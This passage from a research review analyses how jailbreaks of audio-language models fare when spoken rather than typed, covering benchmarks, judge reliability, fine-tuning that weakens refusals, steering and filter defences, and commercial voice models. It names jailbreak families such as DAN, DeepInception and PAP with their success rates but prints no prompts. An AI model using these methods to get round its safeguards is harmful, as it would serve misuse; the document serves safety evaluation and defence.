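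The two measures differed much more on SALMONN-7B in the emotion study by Feng, Liu and colleagues, where speech raised the rate of non-refusals by 67.14 points but the rate of unsafe replies by only 4.47. Counting refusal phrases can also miss harm. In text, about 20% of SALMONN-7B's replies contained no refusal phrase, yet a judge model rated 23.7% unsafe. Some replies must therefore have contained both a refusal phrase and harmful content, as a reply would if it opened with an apology and then answered the question anyway.

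### A benchmark with three measures

The same mismatch is larger in AJailBench, a set of 1,495 spoken jailbreaks in ten categories of misuse that Song, Jiang and colleagues (2026) present in *Audio Jailbreak*. (The similarly named *AudioJailbreak*, with its results on length limits, is by a different team.) In the preprint by Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025), which has detailed results for seven models, 13.7% of SALMONN's replies contained no refusal phrase, but GPT-4o, as judge model, found a policy violation in 57.7% of all its replies. At least 44% of the replies therefore contained a refusal phrase and still broke the policy, according to the judge. Song and colleagues describe SALMONN as extremely strict because so few of its replies lacked a refusal phrase, but its violation rate was about the same as DiVA's, at 58.0%.

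AJailBench has a text comparison for four of the seven models, shown here with all three measures of harm.

| Model | No refusal phrase, text → speech | Policy violation, text → speech | Toxicity from 1 to 5, text → speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 64.8% → 55.2% | 71.6% → 66.4% | 3.26 → 3.34 |
| LLaMA-Omni | 67.7% → 85.2% | 65.8% → 74.7% | 3.17 → 3.34 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67.2% → 54.8% | 80.1% → 77.3% | 3.36 → 3.56 |
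| GPT-4o | 31.7% → 19.0% | 49.6% → 35.0% | 3.07 → 2.65 |

Song and colleagues conclude that models behave very consistently in text and speech, and that GPT-4o is stricter in speech. All three measures support the finding on GPT-4o. LLaMA-Omni, however, is less safe in speech on all three, by up to 17.5 points, which does not fit their conclusion that models behave consistently. The results for Qwen2-Audio and Gemini depend on the measure. Both refused more often and violated policy less often in speech, but their replies were slightly more toxic.

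These gaps don't measure the effect of modality alone, because the text results come from what the paper calls the "base text-only models". For Qwen2-Audio, that would be the language model its developers started from, so the comparison also includes any safety the model lost during audio training. Yang and colleagues put that loss at about 14 points for two Qwen models, more than the whole 9.6-point difference in refusals here. It is less clear what a text-only base model means for GPT-4o or Gemini.

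The selection of prompts also favours text. Song and colleagues collected jailbreaks from published papers, online forums and automatic tools, and kept only those that had worked in text on ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. A set chosen this way will contain many prompts that worked because of their wording or by luck, so its success rate is likely to fall in any other setting, including speech. A fairer test would fix the list of prompts before trying them as text or speech.

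The benchmark's second part shows what can happen when an attack targets the measure itself. An automatic search distorts each recording to make the model's reply as unlike a typical refusal as possible. These are the results for the five models that the team tested with both clean and distorted recordings.

| Model | No refusal phrase, clean → distorted | Policy violation, clean → distorted |
|---|---|---|
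| SALMONN | 35.6% → 43.3% | 57.7% → 47.1% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 49.1% → 52.6% | 66.4% → 53.7% |
| DiVA | 58.0% → 67.4% | 58.0% → 50.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.1% → 73.7% | 77.3% → 75.3% |
| GPT-4o | 23.5% → 31.4% | 35.0% → 24.9% |

Every model refused less often but also violated the policy less often. The replies became less relevant to the prompt, so the models may simply have misunderstood some of the recordings the search found. Toxicity rose slightly on four of the five models, which gives some support to the paper's conclusion that distortion makes them less safe. Reporting only refusals would have made the evidence for that conclusion look much stronger than it is.

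The clean results in this table also differ from the main results above. SALMONN's non-refusal rate is 35.6% here instead of 13.7%, and Gemini's is 61.1% instead of 54.8%, although the policy violations are identical. With the higher figure, Gemini's drop from text to speech would be 6.1 points instead of 12.4.

### What a judge model counts as harmful

Judge models avoid the problems of a phrase list, but researchers give them different instructions. In JALMBench, a reply scores a 4, enough to count as a success, if it contains content that OpenAI's usage policy clearly prohibits, even if it doesn't directly do what the user wanted. Feng and colleagues use an open safety model and count a reply as a success only if it gives real help with the harmful request.

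Chen, Song and colleagues described a reply in which Qwen2-Audio ignored the final question of an ICA prompt and answered the one in the worked example. This reply would probably count as a success for Peng and colleagues and as a failure under the stricter rule. Spoken prompts seem to produce more replies like this because models lose track of long recordings, so the rule for borderline replies can affect results for speech more than for text.

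Within a single study, the judges look reliable. In JALMBench, GPT-4o rated 1,080 replies three times each, and its ratings differed in only 0.83% of cases. Ratings from two other judge models mostly matched its own, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.913, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Human reviewers checked 180 replies and overruled the judge on three that it had marked as unsafe. (The paper describes this sample as nine kinds of prompt, twelve models and two replies for each, which would make 216.) Feng and colleagues also found good agreement between their judge and human ratings, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.858, on a similar scale.

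Judging errors are unlikely to explain gaps of 10 or 20 points, but they could matter for gaps of 2 or 3 points if the judge made more mistakes with one form of input than the other. The checks in JALMBench can't rule this out because they cover only replies to spoken prompts.

### How much chance can explain

The test of the ChatGPT app by Shen and colleagues was small. A 95% confidence interval shows how far its success rates could be from the result of a much larger test of the same kind. The Wilson interval works well for small samples. With an observed rate $\hat{p}$ from $n$ trials and $z = 1.96$, it is

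$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

| Spoken prompt | Answered | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 7 of 30 | 23.3% | 12% to 41% |
| Question inside a jailbreak | 5 of 150 | 3.3% | 1.4% to 7.6% |

The intervals don't overlap, so chance probably doesn't explain why these jailbreaks did worse than the plain questions. The size of the difference is much less certain, since the true rate for plain questions could be anywhere from twice to more than twenty times the rate for jailbroken ones.

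The second interval is also narrower than it should be. The formula treats the 150 trials as independent, but they combine only five jailbreaks with the same 30 questions. If the app recognised one of the five, it would refuse all 30 prompts built from it. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about jailbreaks in general, though it is good evidence about those five.

JALMBench has a similar problem for single models. A success rate of 20% has a margin of error of about 11 points either way with 50 requests, and about 5 points with 246. In the ICLR edition, ten of the twelve models answered plain requests more often in speech than in text, but the gap was under 4 points for eight of them. For SALMONN and Qwen2-Audio, it was 0.4 points, or one request.

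A small gap can still be meaningful, because the model gets the same requests in both forms. What matters then is how many requests changed in each direction. If a model answered $b$ requests only in speech and $c$ only in text, the gap is $(b-c)/n$, and its standard error is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(b+c) - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

In JALMBench, VITA-1.5 answered 31 of the 246 plain requests in text and 36 in speech, a gap of 2.0 percentage points. If it answered the same 31 in both forms and five more in speech, the margin of error is about 1.8 points, and the gap is probably real. If it answered 20 requests only in speech and 15 only in text, the margin is 4.7 points, and the gap could easily be chance. The published totals fit both cases, so JALMBench's small gaps can't be interpreted without the results for each request.

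## How model design and training decide whether text safety reaches speech

In the ICLR edition of JALMBench, Peng and colleagues compare three open models, one of which has a gap of almost 50 points between text and speech on plain harmful requests. Chance and scoring can explain small gaps, but not one that large.

| Model | How it takes in sound | Text | Speech | Modality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
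| LLaMA-Omni | Continuous encoder | 9.6% | 58.9% | +49.3 |
| Qwen2-Audio | Continuous encoder | 6.9% | 7.3% | +0.4 |
| GLM-4-Voice | Discrete audio tokens | 18.7% | 26.4% | +7.7 |

The same edition also lists a lower spoken rate for GLM-4-Voice, 19.5%, which would reduce its gap to 0.8 points.

Peng and colleagues think the two designs need different safety work. With a continuous encoder, refusals learned on text may not apply to the vectors for speech, so developers also have to teach the model to refuse spoken requests. GLM-4-Voice's developers trained it on interleaved data, in which text and audio tokens alternate within one sequence. This teaches the model to treat the two alike, and Peng and colleagues hypothesize that speech then inherits part of the safety of text. Their hypothesis fits GLM-4-Voice well only if the lower of the two spoken rates is right.

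Besides the success rates, their evidence is a set of plots of the models' final-layer representations. In LLaMA-Omni, harmless requests, harmful requests and jailbreaks form separate clusters when typed but lie close together when spoken, so the model may have trouble telling harmful speech from harmless. Qwen2-Audio separates the spoken requests more clearly, and in GLM-4-Voice the spoken and typed versions lie close together. The plots fit the hypothesis, but they come from t-SNE, which draws vectors with thousands of dimensions in two and shows which points are neighbours much more reliably than how far apart two clusters are.

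### The other models in the benchmark

Qwen2-Audio has a continuous encoder, yet it still refuses harmful requests when they are spoken. Peng and colleagues conclude that it must have some safety alignment for audio, but they infer this from the same low jailbreak success rate and clear plot that the alignment is supposed to explain. This makes the hypothesis hard to disprove, because any continuous-encoder model that refuses spoken requests can be assumed to have had the necessary training.

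The earlier edition of JALMBench gives text and speech results for all ten open models. It used only 50 requests, so a gap of 6 percentage points is a difference of three requests.

| Design | Model | Text | Speech | Modality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous encoder | LLaMA-Omni | 2% | 66% | +64 |
| | VITA-1.0 | 12% | 42% | +30 |
| | Qwen2-Audio | 0% | 4% | +4 |
| | DiVA | 4% | 4% | 0 |
| | VITA-1.5 | 4% | 0% | −4 |
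| | Freeze-Omni | 6% | 0% | −6 |
| | SALMONN | 38% | 32% | −6 |
| Discrete audio tokens | GLM-4-Voice | 10% | 12% | +2 |
| | SpeechGPT | 24% | 6% | −18 |
| | Spirit LM | 68% | 30% | −38 |

Five of the seven models with continuous encoders have small gaps. In the ICLR edition, which has 246 requests, five of the seven also have small gaps, of about 3 points or less. A continuous encoder evidently doesn't have to weaken refusals, and LLaMA-Omni is an outlier among models with this design.

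DiVA is the best model to compare with LLaMA-Omni because both use the same encoder, Whisper-large-v3, and language models of the same size from the Llama 3 family. LLaMA-Omni answered 58.9% of the plain spoken requests in the ICLR edition, while DiVA answered 7.7%. To connect the encoder to the language model, LLaMA-Omni joins neighbouring stretches of sound and projects them directly, while DiVA condenses the sound with a small extra network. The models also differ in training. DiVA's developers used distillation, which trains one system to imitate another, to align speech with text. Either difference could explain the gap, but the choice between vectors and tokens can't, since both models use vectors.

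The models with discrete tokens provide even less evidence. SpeechGPT and Spirit LM answered fewer harmful requests in speech, but Peng and colleagues attribute this to poor speech understanding. That leaves GLM-4-Voice as the only informative example. However, Peng and colleagues list its language model as GLM-4-9B-Base, and a "base" model normally hasn't had refusal training. GLM-4-Voice therefore presumably learned to refuse during or after its audio training. If that training covered both text and speech, the model would answer harmful requests at similar rates in both, even if no refusal behavior carried over from text to speech.

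The modality gap is also a poor measure of a model's overall safety. At the 26.4% rate, GLM-4-Voice answered about 3.6 times as many spoken requests as Qwen2-Audio, mainly because its refusals were already weaker in text.

To find out whether it matters if a model receives audio as vectors or tokens, a developer would have to add each type of audio input to the same language model, using the same data, and train each version with and without spoken refusals. The models in JALMBench differ in all of these respects at once.

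### Harmless training data can change spoken refusals

Comparing one model before and after a change avoids most of these problems. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2026) makes this comparison for fine-tuning, a short extra round of training that adapts a finished model to a particular use. The researchers trained the models on harmless spoken questions with answers, without trying to weaken their safety. They kept the audio encoder fixed, so only later parts of the model could change.

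To compare speech with text, the team used the quarter of the harmless questions that were closest in meaning to harmful requests. They trained one copy of each model on the recordings and another on their transcripts, with the same settings and number of training steps. Then they read the 520 AdvBench requests aloud to every copy and used a classifier to identify harmful replies. The table gives the success rates for these spoken requests.

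| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on speech | After fine-tuning on text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.69% | 20.19% | 2.12% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.19% | 9.42% | 16.35% |

Audio Flamingo 3 answered 40 of the spoken harmful requests before fine-tuning, 105 after fine-tuning on harmless spoken questions, and 11 after fine-tuning on the same questions as text. Both kinds of training made Qwen2.5-Omni less safe, and text had the larger effect. A developer who updates a model with text alone therefore can't assume that its refusals of spoken requests will stay the same. All the harmful requests were spoken, so these results don't measure a modality gap.

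Roh and colleagues attribute the opposite patterns to the path from the encoder to the language model. Audio Flamingo 3 has a two-layer projector that, in their account, compresses speech into a narrow region of the input space, far from where the language model learned to refuse. Refusals in that region are fragile, and training on speech weakens them further. Qwen2.5-Omni passes the encoder's output on with little change, so its speech vectors stay closer to those for text. Training on text then disturbs the area where the model's refusals for both kinds of input originate. (Qwen2.5-Omni has a projector too, according to Chen and colleagues, so the two designs differ only in degree.)

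This explains some of the results better than others. If Audio Flamingo 3's representations of speech are far from those of text, training on text should leave its refusals of spoken requests roughly unchanged, but they became noticeably stronger. Closeness between speech and text could explain why text training affects these refusals in Qwen2.5-Omni, but not why it does more damage than training on speech. Both models use a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 language model, which makes the comparison fairer than most. But their audio training differed, and two models are too few to separate the effect of that training from the effect of the projector.

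The team also looked for changes inside the models by computing a refusal direction from the difference between requests that each original model refused and requests that it answered. In Audio Flamingo 3, the refusal signal in layers 20 to 26 collapsed after training on speech but persisted after training on text, in line with the success rates. In Qwen2.5-Omni, both kinds of training weakened the signal, and training on text weakened it more. This second result deserves little weight because the original Qwen2.5-Omni refused 519 requests and answered only one, so its refusal direction depends on the peculiarities of that one request.

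### How much the choice of training data matters

Selecting questions close in meaning to harmful ones caused some of the damage to Audio Flamingo 3. A random quarter of the recordings raised the attack success rate on the model to 13.85%, an increase about half as large as the selected quarter caused. With half of the recordings, however, random selection did more damage (18.27% against 14.23%), so closeness in meaning is a poor predictor of damage for this model.

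The choice of training data mattered far more for Kimi-Audio, an open model that combines continuous features with discrete tokens. Attacks on it succeeded 4.62% of the time before fine-tuning, 5.38% after training on a random quarter of the data and 87.12% after training on the quarter closest in meaning to harmful requests. A short round of training on harmless data was enough to remove most of any safety the tokens may have helped the model inherit from text. Roh and colleagues couldn't run the text comparison on Kimi-Audio because its public training code requires audio.

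The results also vary erratically with the amount of training data. When the team trained Kimi-Audio on random 25%, 50% and 75% subsets of the recordings, its success rate was 5.38%, 2.88% and 32.69%, respectively. Individual training runs seem to vary a lot, so small differences between conditions may not be meaningful. All three models also use encoders from the Whisper family, and one synthesiser read all the harmful requests.

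Fine-tuning on the quarter of harmless questions farthest in meaning from harmful ones avoided the problem on two of the models. Audio Flamingo 3 and Kimi-Audio both ended at 3.27%, lower than before fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-Omni still rose from 0.19% to 5.19%.

A typed instruction to refuse harmful requests brought attack success on AdvBench close to zero on badly affected versions of all three models. Roh and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning had left the models able to recognise harmful speech but less likely to refuse it. They cite the fixed encoder as evidence, but the language model may interpret the same vectors differently after fine-tuning. The effect of the typed instruction is better evidence, because a model that couldn't recognise harmful requests couldn't selectively refuse them. Such a model could also bring attack success close to zero by refusing everything, though, so the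 conclusion depends on whether the models still answer harmless requests under the same instruction.

A more direct remedy would be to train models on spoken harmful requests paired with refusals. In *SARSteer*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) review earlier defences and name only two made for audio-language models: RRS, which uses safety training, and ALMGuard, which looks for "safety shortcuts" in a model. They consider fine-tuning effective when the data are good, but resource-intensive, so they try to change the model's behaviour without training it. Roh and colleagues fine-tuned only on harmless data, so their experiments can't show how much training on refusals of spoken requests would add to a model's text safety.

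### Refusal signals from speech and from text

Lin and colleagues use activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activations while it writes a reply. If $h$ is the activation in one layer and $v$ the steering vector, the new activation is

$$h' = h + \alpha v,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Researchers had already used such vectors to make text models refuse more often. Lin and colleagues first tried to obtain them from speech.

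For this they built pairs of spoken requests with similar wording, one harmful and one safe. For example, they paired a question about making a fake bank statement with one about getting an official one. They then computed two vectors from the average activations:

1. The average for safe speech minus the average for harmful speech.
2. The average for harmful speech that the model refused minus the average for harmful speech that it answered.

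Both vectors made Qwen2-Audio much less safe. The attack success rate on spoken harmful questions rose from 51.6% to 84.0% with the first vector and to 90.8% with the second.

Lin and colleagues explain the failure with t-SNE plots of Qwen2-Audio. Typed harmful and safe requests overlap in the early layers and separate in the middle ones, while spoken requests are separate from the early layers onward. They argue that speech therefore has no shared region where a vector could lead from one group to the other, so the vectors act as noise.

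The result for the first vector has a simpler explanation. Adding "safe minus harmful" makes a harmful request look more like a safe one inside the model, and a model normally answers safe requests. When Foo and Lee removed the opposite direction, "harmful minus harmless", from the activations of Qwen2.5-Omni, the model also refused less. The rise to 84.0% may therefore mean that a direction taken from speech has a strong effect but points the wrong way for a defence. The second vector is better evidence for the team's view, since adding it should have produced more refusals. But that vector also reflects differences in subject between the requests a model refuses and those it answers.

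SARSteer, the method that Lin and colleagues propose, takes its vector from text instead. The team gives the model a harmful recording twice, once as it is and once with a typed refusal sentence added, and averages the change in activation over 100 recordings:

$$\hat{v} = \mu_{\text{with refusal text}} - \mu_{\text{without}}.$$

The recording is the same both times, so its voice and subject largely cancel out and the difference reflects the typed sentence. This matching may explain some of SARSteer's success, in addition to the use of text.

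The vector $\hat{v}$ alone also makes the model refuse safe requests. The team therefore finds the ten directions in which activations for safe requests vary most and removes them from the vector. If these directions are the columns of a matrix $U$, the final vector is

$$\hat{v}_{\perp} = (I - UU^{\top})\,\hat{v}.$$

To check for unnecessary refusals, Lin and colleagues use a balanced refusal rate, which combines the refusal rates for harmful requests and for their safe counterparts:

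$$\text{BRR} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[R_{\text{harmful}} + (1 - R_{\text{safe}})\right].$$

A perfect model scores 100%, while a model that refuses everything or nothing scores 50%. The table shows the results on Qwen2-Audio. AdaShield and FigStep are typed defensive prompts that other researchers developed for models that accept images. The spoken jailbreaks come from Song and colleagues' benchmark, AJailBench.

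| Defence | Success, harmful questions | Success, spoken jailbreaks | Balanced refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6% | 48.8% | 70.2% |
| Vector from safe and harmful speech | 84.0% | 38.5% | 60.8% |
| Vector from refused and answered speech | 90.8% | 49.0% | 54.2% |
| AdaShield prompt | 30.0% | 19.0% | 69.8% |
| FigStep prompt | 12.0% | 19.0% | 63.2% |
| SARSteer | 10.8% | 18.0% | 80.0% |

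SARSteer and the FigStep prompt stopped about the same share of harmful questions, but the FigStep prompt also raised refusals of safe requests from 21.6% to 63.6%. SARSteer made the model's refusals more selective, with harmful requests refused about 60 percentage points more often than safe ones, compared with 40 points without a defence.

SARSteer's advantage is smaller against jailbreaks. On Qwen2-Audio, it stopped only slightly more jailbreaks than either prompt. On Kimi-Audio, it lowered jailbreak success from 17.0% to 11.0%, but AdaShield lowered it to 1.5%. AdaShield also lowered Kimi-Audio's balanced refusal rate to 52.6%, close to the score for refusing everything, whereas SARSteer raised it from 61.4% to 88.8%. SARSteer hardly affected scores for general audio skills, which went from 7.43 to 7.53 out of 10 on Qwen2-Audio and from 7.20 to 7.10 on Kimi-Audio.

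### What safety in text guarantees for speech

Chen and colleagues also apply their transfer theorem to defences. Suppose that a collection of prompts produces unsafe replies in text with probability at most $\varepsilon$, and that the KL divergence between the spoken and written representations is at most $\delta$. Then

$$P_{\text{audio}}(\text{unsafe}) \le \varepsilon + \sqrt{\delta/2}.$$

The lowest KL divergence that Chen and colleagues report for a jailbreak on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B is 0.02. At that value, if the text risk is 5%, the speech risk is at most 15%, three times as high. Guaranteeing a speech risk of no more than 10% at the same text risk would require a KL divergence of 0.005 or less, a quarter of the lowest reported value. The formula gives no useful limit for InteractiveOmni, where the KL estimates are above 2.

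The limit also covers only the average over a collection of prompts, while an attacker may need just one that works. The KL divergence for one kind of jailbreak can't be used to predict another's, so a developer would have to know the attack in advance. Chen and colleagues point out a further exception, in which an attacker alters the sound itself to break the match between speech and text. They leave an experimental test of the defence result to later work.

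In their tests on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the share of plain requests that got no refusal rose from 2% in text to 20% in speech. If the theorem's assumptions hold, a difference this large requires a KL divergence of at least 0.065 for these requests. The mean StrongREJECT score rose only from 0.02 to 0.04, so most of the additional replies contained little harmful help. Across all five models they tested, the share without a refusal rose from 10% to 26%. The tendency to refuse therefore carried over less completely than the low harm scores suggest.

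### Filters and defensive prompts

A filter on replies does not depend on how a model represents speech, because the reply is text whether the request was spoken or typed. In the earlier edition of JALMBench, Peng and colleagues tested two such filters, the open model LLaMA-Guard and Microsoft's Azure content filter. They also tested three typed defensive prompts, which tell the model to check the audio or to refuse harmful requests. The table gives average success rates across twelve models for plain requests and text jailbreaks read aloud.

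| Defence | Plain request | DAN | DI | ICA | PAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.3% | 25.0% | 21.0% | 10.8% | 93.3% |
| LLaMA-Guard filter | 0.2% | 10.7% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 89.7% |
| Azure filter | 11.8% | 6.3% | 15.7% | 7.5% | 92.0% |
| JailbreakBench prompt | 8.2% | 15.0% | 20.3% | 10.7% | 87.8% |
| FigStep prompt | 6.3% | 16.3% | 10.7% | 14.3% | 81.2% |
| AdaShield prompt | 4.5% | 7.3% | 9.3% | 9.7% | 57.2% |

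LLaMA-Guard stopped almost all harmful replies to plain requests, DI and ICA, but fewer than 60% of those to DAN. Azure stopped more of the replies to DAN but far fewer of those to DI. The two filters evidently miss different replies, so using both might stop more than either alone.

Neither filter seems to help much against PAP, but PAP's forty tries per request make the filters look weaker than they are. With LLaMA-Guard, successful attacks took 18.7 prompts on average instead of 11.1, so the filter blocked many individual replies even though the final success rate barely changed. The filter only delays an attacker with unlimited tries, but it would be more useful to a service that limits repeated attempts.

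AdaShield was the only defence that greatly reduced PAP's success rate, from 93.3% to 57.2%. This result shows that typed safety instructions can influence how a model responds to speech. But defensive prompts don't always help. ICA's success rate rose from 10.8% to 14.3% under the FigStep prompt.

Peng and colleagues tested how much these defences reduce accuracy, using 455 spoken multiple-choice questions about general knowledge. AdaShield lowered accuracy by about 6.3 percentage points and the LLaMA-Guard filter by 0.1. Across plain requests and all eight attacks in the benchmark, including those made for audio, the filter reduced the success rate by 16.2 points, which is most of the 19.7-point reduction from AdaShield.

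General-knowledge questions are unlikely to resemble harmful requests, though, so testing with them can miss unnecessary refusals. On Qwen2-Audio, Lin and colleagues found that AdaShield lowered the general audio score only from 7.43 to 7.39, but raised refusals of safe requests that sound harmful from 21.6% to 36.0%. The reply filters would also need testing on such requests before a developer could conclude that they barely reduce the model's usefulness.

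## What is known about GPT-4o voice and other commercial voice models

With an open model, researchers can remove a filter or change a typed instruction and measure the effect. A commercial voice product combines refusal training with both of these safeguards, and outsiders usually see only the final reply. The developer can test each part separately, so its results are useful even though it has an interest in how they look.

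OpenAI published such results for GPT-4o's voice mode in August 2024. They are now out of date because ChatGPT switched to a new generation of voice models on 8 July 2026 (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT‑Live*, 2026). But they compare text and speech directly, which OpenAI's safety report on the new models does not do.

### OpenAI's own tests of GPT-4o

For its 2024 report on GPT-4o's risks and safeguards, the *GPT-4o System Card*, OpenAI converted the prompts from its existing text safety tests into synthetic speech and played them to the model. It then used its existing rule-based text classifier to grade transcripts of the model's spoken answers. The two scores measured how often the model avoided unsafe content and how often it avoided refusing a harmless request. The table converts both into failure rates.

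| Comparison | Unsafe replies, text → speech | Harmless requests refused, text → speech |
|---|---|---|
| Main report | 5% → 7% | 19% → 18% |
| Appendix | 1% → 0% | 11% → 9% |

OpenAI concludes that refusals carried over well from text to speech. Both comparisons support this, though text was slightly safer in one and speech in the other. OpenAI doesn't explain why the figures differ or say how many prompts it used. If the text and speech results came from independent samples, reliably distinguishing 5% from 7% would take about 1,100 prompts in each form. Speech was also at least as safe as text in all six severe categories in the appendix, such as extremist propaganda and instructions for self-harm.

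The results suggest that GPT-4o refused plain harmful requests about equally well in text and speech, but they provide little evidence about text jailbreaks read aloud, because OpenAI reports no separate score for jailbreaks. The method would also miss some of these attacks. OpenAI notes that a synthesiser loses information when a text relies on symbols or white space, so the company left out such tasks or rewrote the prompts first. That is reasonable for testing ordinary conversations, but a jailbreak like ReNeLLM consists largely of such formatting.

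OpenAI also admits that synthetic recordings may not capture the varied intonation, background noise and overlapping voices of real speech, and that a transcript of the model's answer leaves out anything harmful in the sound itself.

To check one part of the first problem, OpenAI tested GPT-4o with 27 English voices from speakers in many countries and found no difference in safety behaviour between them. It had trained the model on varied voices to make its behaviour consistent. OpenAI also mentions anecdotal evidence that poor recordings, background noise, echoes and interruptions while the model was speaking made it less safe. It gives no figures, so a 2-point gap measured with clean recordings could be larger in a noisy room.

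### Two commercial models in JALMBench

Independent tests have concentrated on jailbreaks. JALMBench includes two commercial models, GPT-4o-Audio and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The table shows how often three jailbreaks succeeded in Peng and colleagues' tests, first in text and then in speech. DI stands for DeepInception.

| Model | Jailbreak | Earlier edition | ICLR edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Audio | DI | 4% → 24% | 2.0% → 24.8% |
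| | DAN | 0% → 0% | 0.8% → 5.7% |
| | PAP | 94% → 90% | 74.4% → 82.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | DI | 28% → 42% | 15.0% → 31.7% |
| | DAN | 22% → 72% | 12.2% → 72.4% |
| | PAP | 96% → 100% | 77.6% → 83.7% |

In the ICLR edition, all three jailbreaks worked better in speech than in text on both models. The smallest absolute increase was for DAN on GPT-4o-Audio, which succeeded on 2 of 246 requests in text and 14 in speech. Even this increase is larger than chance would normally produce, however much the two sets of requests overlap. Only the result for PAP on GPT-4o-Audio changed direction between the editions. In the earlier one, PAP did 4 percentage points worse in speech, a difference of two requests out of 50.

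Open models reacted very differently to DI and DAN. These are the averages for each group.

| Jailbreak | Edition | Two commercial models | Ten open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| DI | Earlier | 16% → 33% | 47.4% → 18.6% |
| | ICLR | 8.5% → 28.3% | 42.4% → 20.5% |
| DAN | Earlier | 11% → 36% | 52.2% → 22.8% |
| | ICLR | 6.5% → 39.1% | 38.5% → 19.6% |

The commercial models were much safer than the open ones when the jailbreaks were written, but less safe on average when they were spoken. Gemini accounts for most of the spoken difference for DAN. Testing only open models would suggest that reading these two jailbreaks aloud weakens them, but the results for these two commercial models suggest the opposite.

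GPT-4o-Audio is one of the six models that received a second of silence with each written prompt. If silence makes it less safe, as it does some open models, its true gaps are larger than the measured ones.

### Do stronger models simply follow long prompts better?

Weaker models may mishear a long spoken jailbreak or lose track of it, while stronger ones follow it to the end. This is an inference, but JALMBench contains some evidence for it. The next table groups the twelve models by accuracy on the benchmark's spoken multiple-choice questions and shows each group's average modality gap, in percentage points, from the ICLR edition.

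| Accuracy on spoken questions | Models | Gap for DI | Gap for DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87% to 89% | GPT-4o-Audio, Gemini 2.0 Flash | +19.8 | +32.6 |
| 52% to 71% | VITA-1.5, GLM-4-Voice | −7.2 | +2.8 |
| 27% to 44% | Qwen2-Audio, DiVA, Freeze-Omni, VITA-1.0, LLaMA-Omni | −10.7 | −3.0 |
| Under 10% | Spirit LM, SpeechGPT, SALMONN | −50.4 | −60.0 |

The two jailbreaks lost more force in speech on models that were worse at answering spoken questions. VITA-1.5, the best of the open models at answering them (71%), was slightly more vulnerable to both jailbreaks in speech than in text.

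Peng and colleagues' results for translated requests support the same conclusion. On the ten open models, the average success rate for plain spoken requests fell from 25.6% in English to 12.1% in the other nine languages. On GPT-4o-Audio it rose from 3.3% to 3.9%, and on Gemini from 5.7% to 6.1%. Commercial models that understand many languages have less accidental protection of this kind. Their rates still varied by language. Gemini, for example, answered 12.6% of the requests in Arabic and 0.4% in German.

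Grouping the models by accuracy has a weakness, though. The three least accurate models had little resistance to these jailbreaks in writing, so success rates against them had a lot of room to fall. Rates against the commercial models started near zero, so they could only rise or stay about the same. Part of the pattern would therefore appear even if comprehension played no role.

Good comprehension also can't explain the whole rise on the commercial models. A model that understood every word of a spoken prompt should comply about as often as one that read it. Gemini answered 72.4% of the spoken DAN prompts but only 12.2% of the written ones, so its refusals must also be weaker in speech. Google may have trained it against DAN mainly in writing, for example, but the experiment doesn't test this.

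Each result for DAN and DI also rests on a single template, and in the earlier edition on only 50 requests. Gemini's results for spoken ICA prompts show how much the choice of template can matter. The attack succeeded 1.2% of the time with one worked example in front of the request, 65.9% with two, and 0.4% with three. If Peng and colleagues had tested only one version, they could have reported that the attack worked on most requests or on almost none.

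### Newer jailbreaks on GPT-4o-audio

DAN and DeepInception had long been public when Peng and colleagues tested them. Chen and colleagues used methods that write new prompts for each request, and tested them on a June 2025 version of GPT-4o-audio. The table shows the mean StrongREJECT score and the non-refusal rate for 100 requests, first in text and then in speech.

| Prompt | StrongREJECT score | Non-refusal rate |
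|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 0.06 → 0.04 | 10% → 27% |
| PAP | 0.75 → 0.74 | 99% → 98% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 0.75 → 0.62 | 89% → 91% |
| ReNeLLM | 0.80 → 0.69 | 98% → 97% |

PAP lost almost no force when read aloud to GPT-4o-audio. AutoDAN-Turbo and ReNeLLM lost some because the model gave less useful answers to the spoken prompts, though it refused them only as often as the written ones. ReNeLLM kept 86% of its text score, about as much as on Qwen3-Omni, perhaps because both models understand speech well.

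The share of plain requests that GPT-4o did not refuse was 17 points higher in speech than in text, while the harm score was slightly lower. By OpenAI's own measure, which counts unsafe content, GPT-4o would look equally safe in both, even though it refused less often in speech.

AutoDAN-Turbo's loss in speech may come partly from the way it refines its prompts by testing them on a target model. If it tests them as text, the prompts will be tuned to how the target responds to text. With prompts that Chen and colleagues selected on Qwen3-Omni instead, AutoDAN-Turbo scored 0.42 in text and 0.49 in speech on GPT-4o-audio, a small gain instead of a loss. PAP scored 0.88 in text and 0.81 in speech, and ReNeLLM scored 0.64 and 0.55.

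These results conflict with JALMBench less than they seem to, because a jailbreak that succeeds 2% of the time in writing can hardly do worse in speech, while one that scores 0.80 has more room to fall. Results from other tests on GPT-4o models are also mixed. Yu and colleagues found a small gain for DeepInception in a neutral voice, but in the benchmark by Song and colleagues, GPT-4o resisted spoken jailbreaks more than written ones.

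### Why the app and the API can give different results

An API lets a researcher send a complete recording to a chosen model and get its reply. The ChatGPT app adds other components around the model, so the same recording can produce a different result there.

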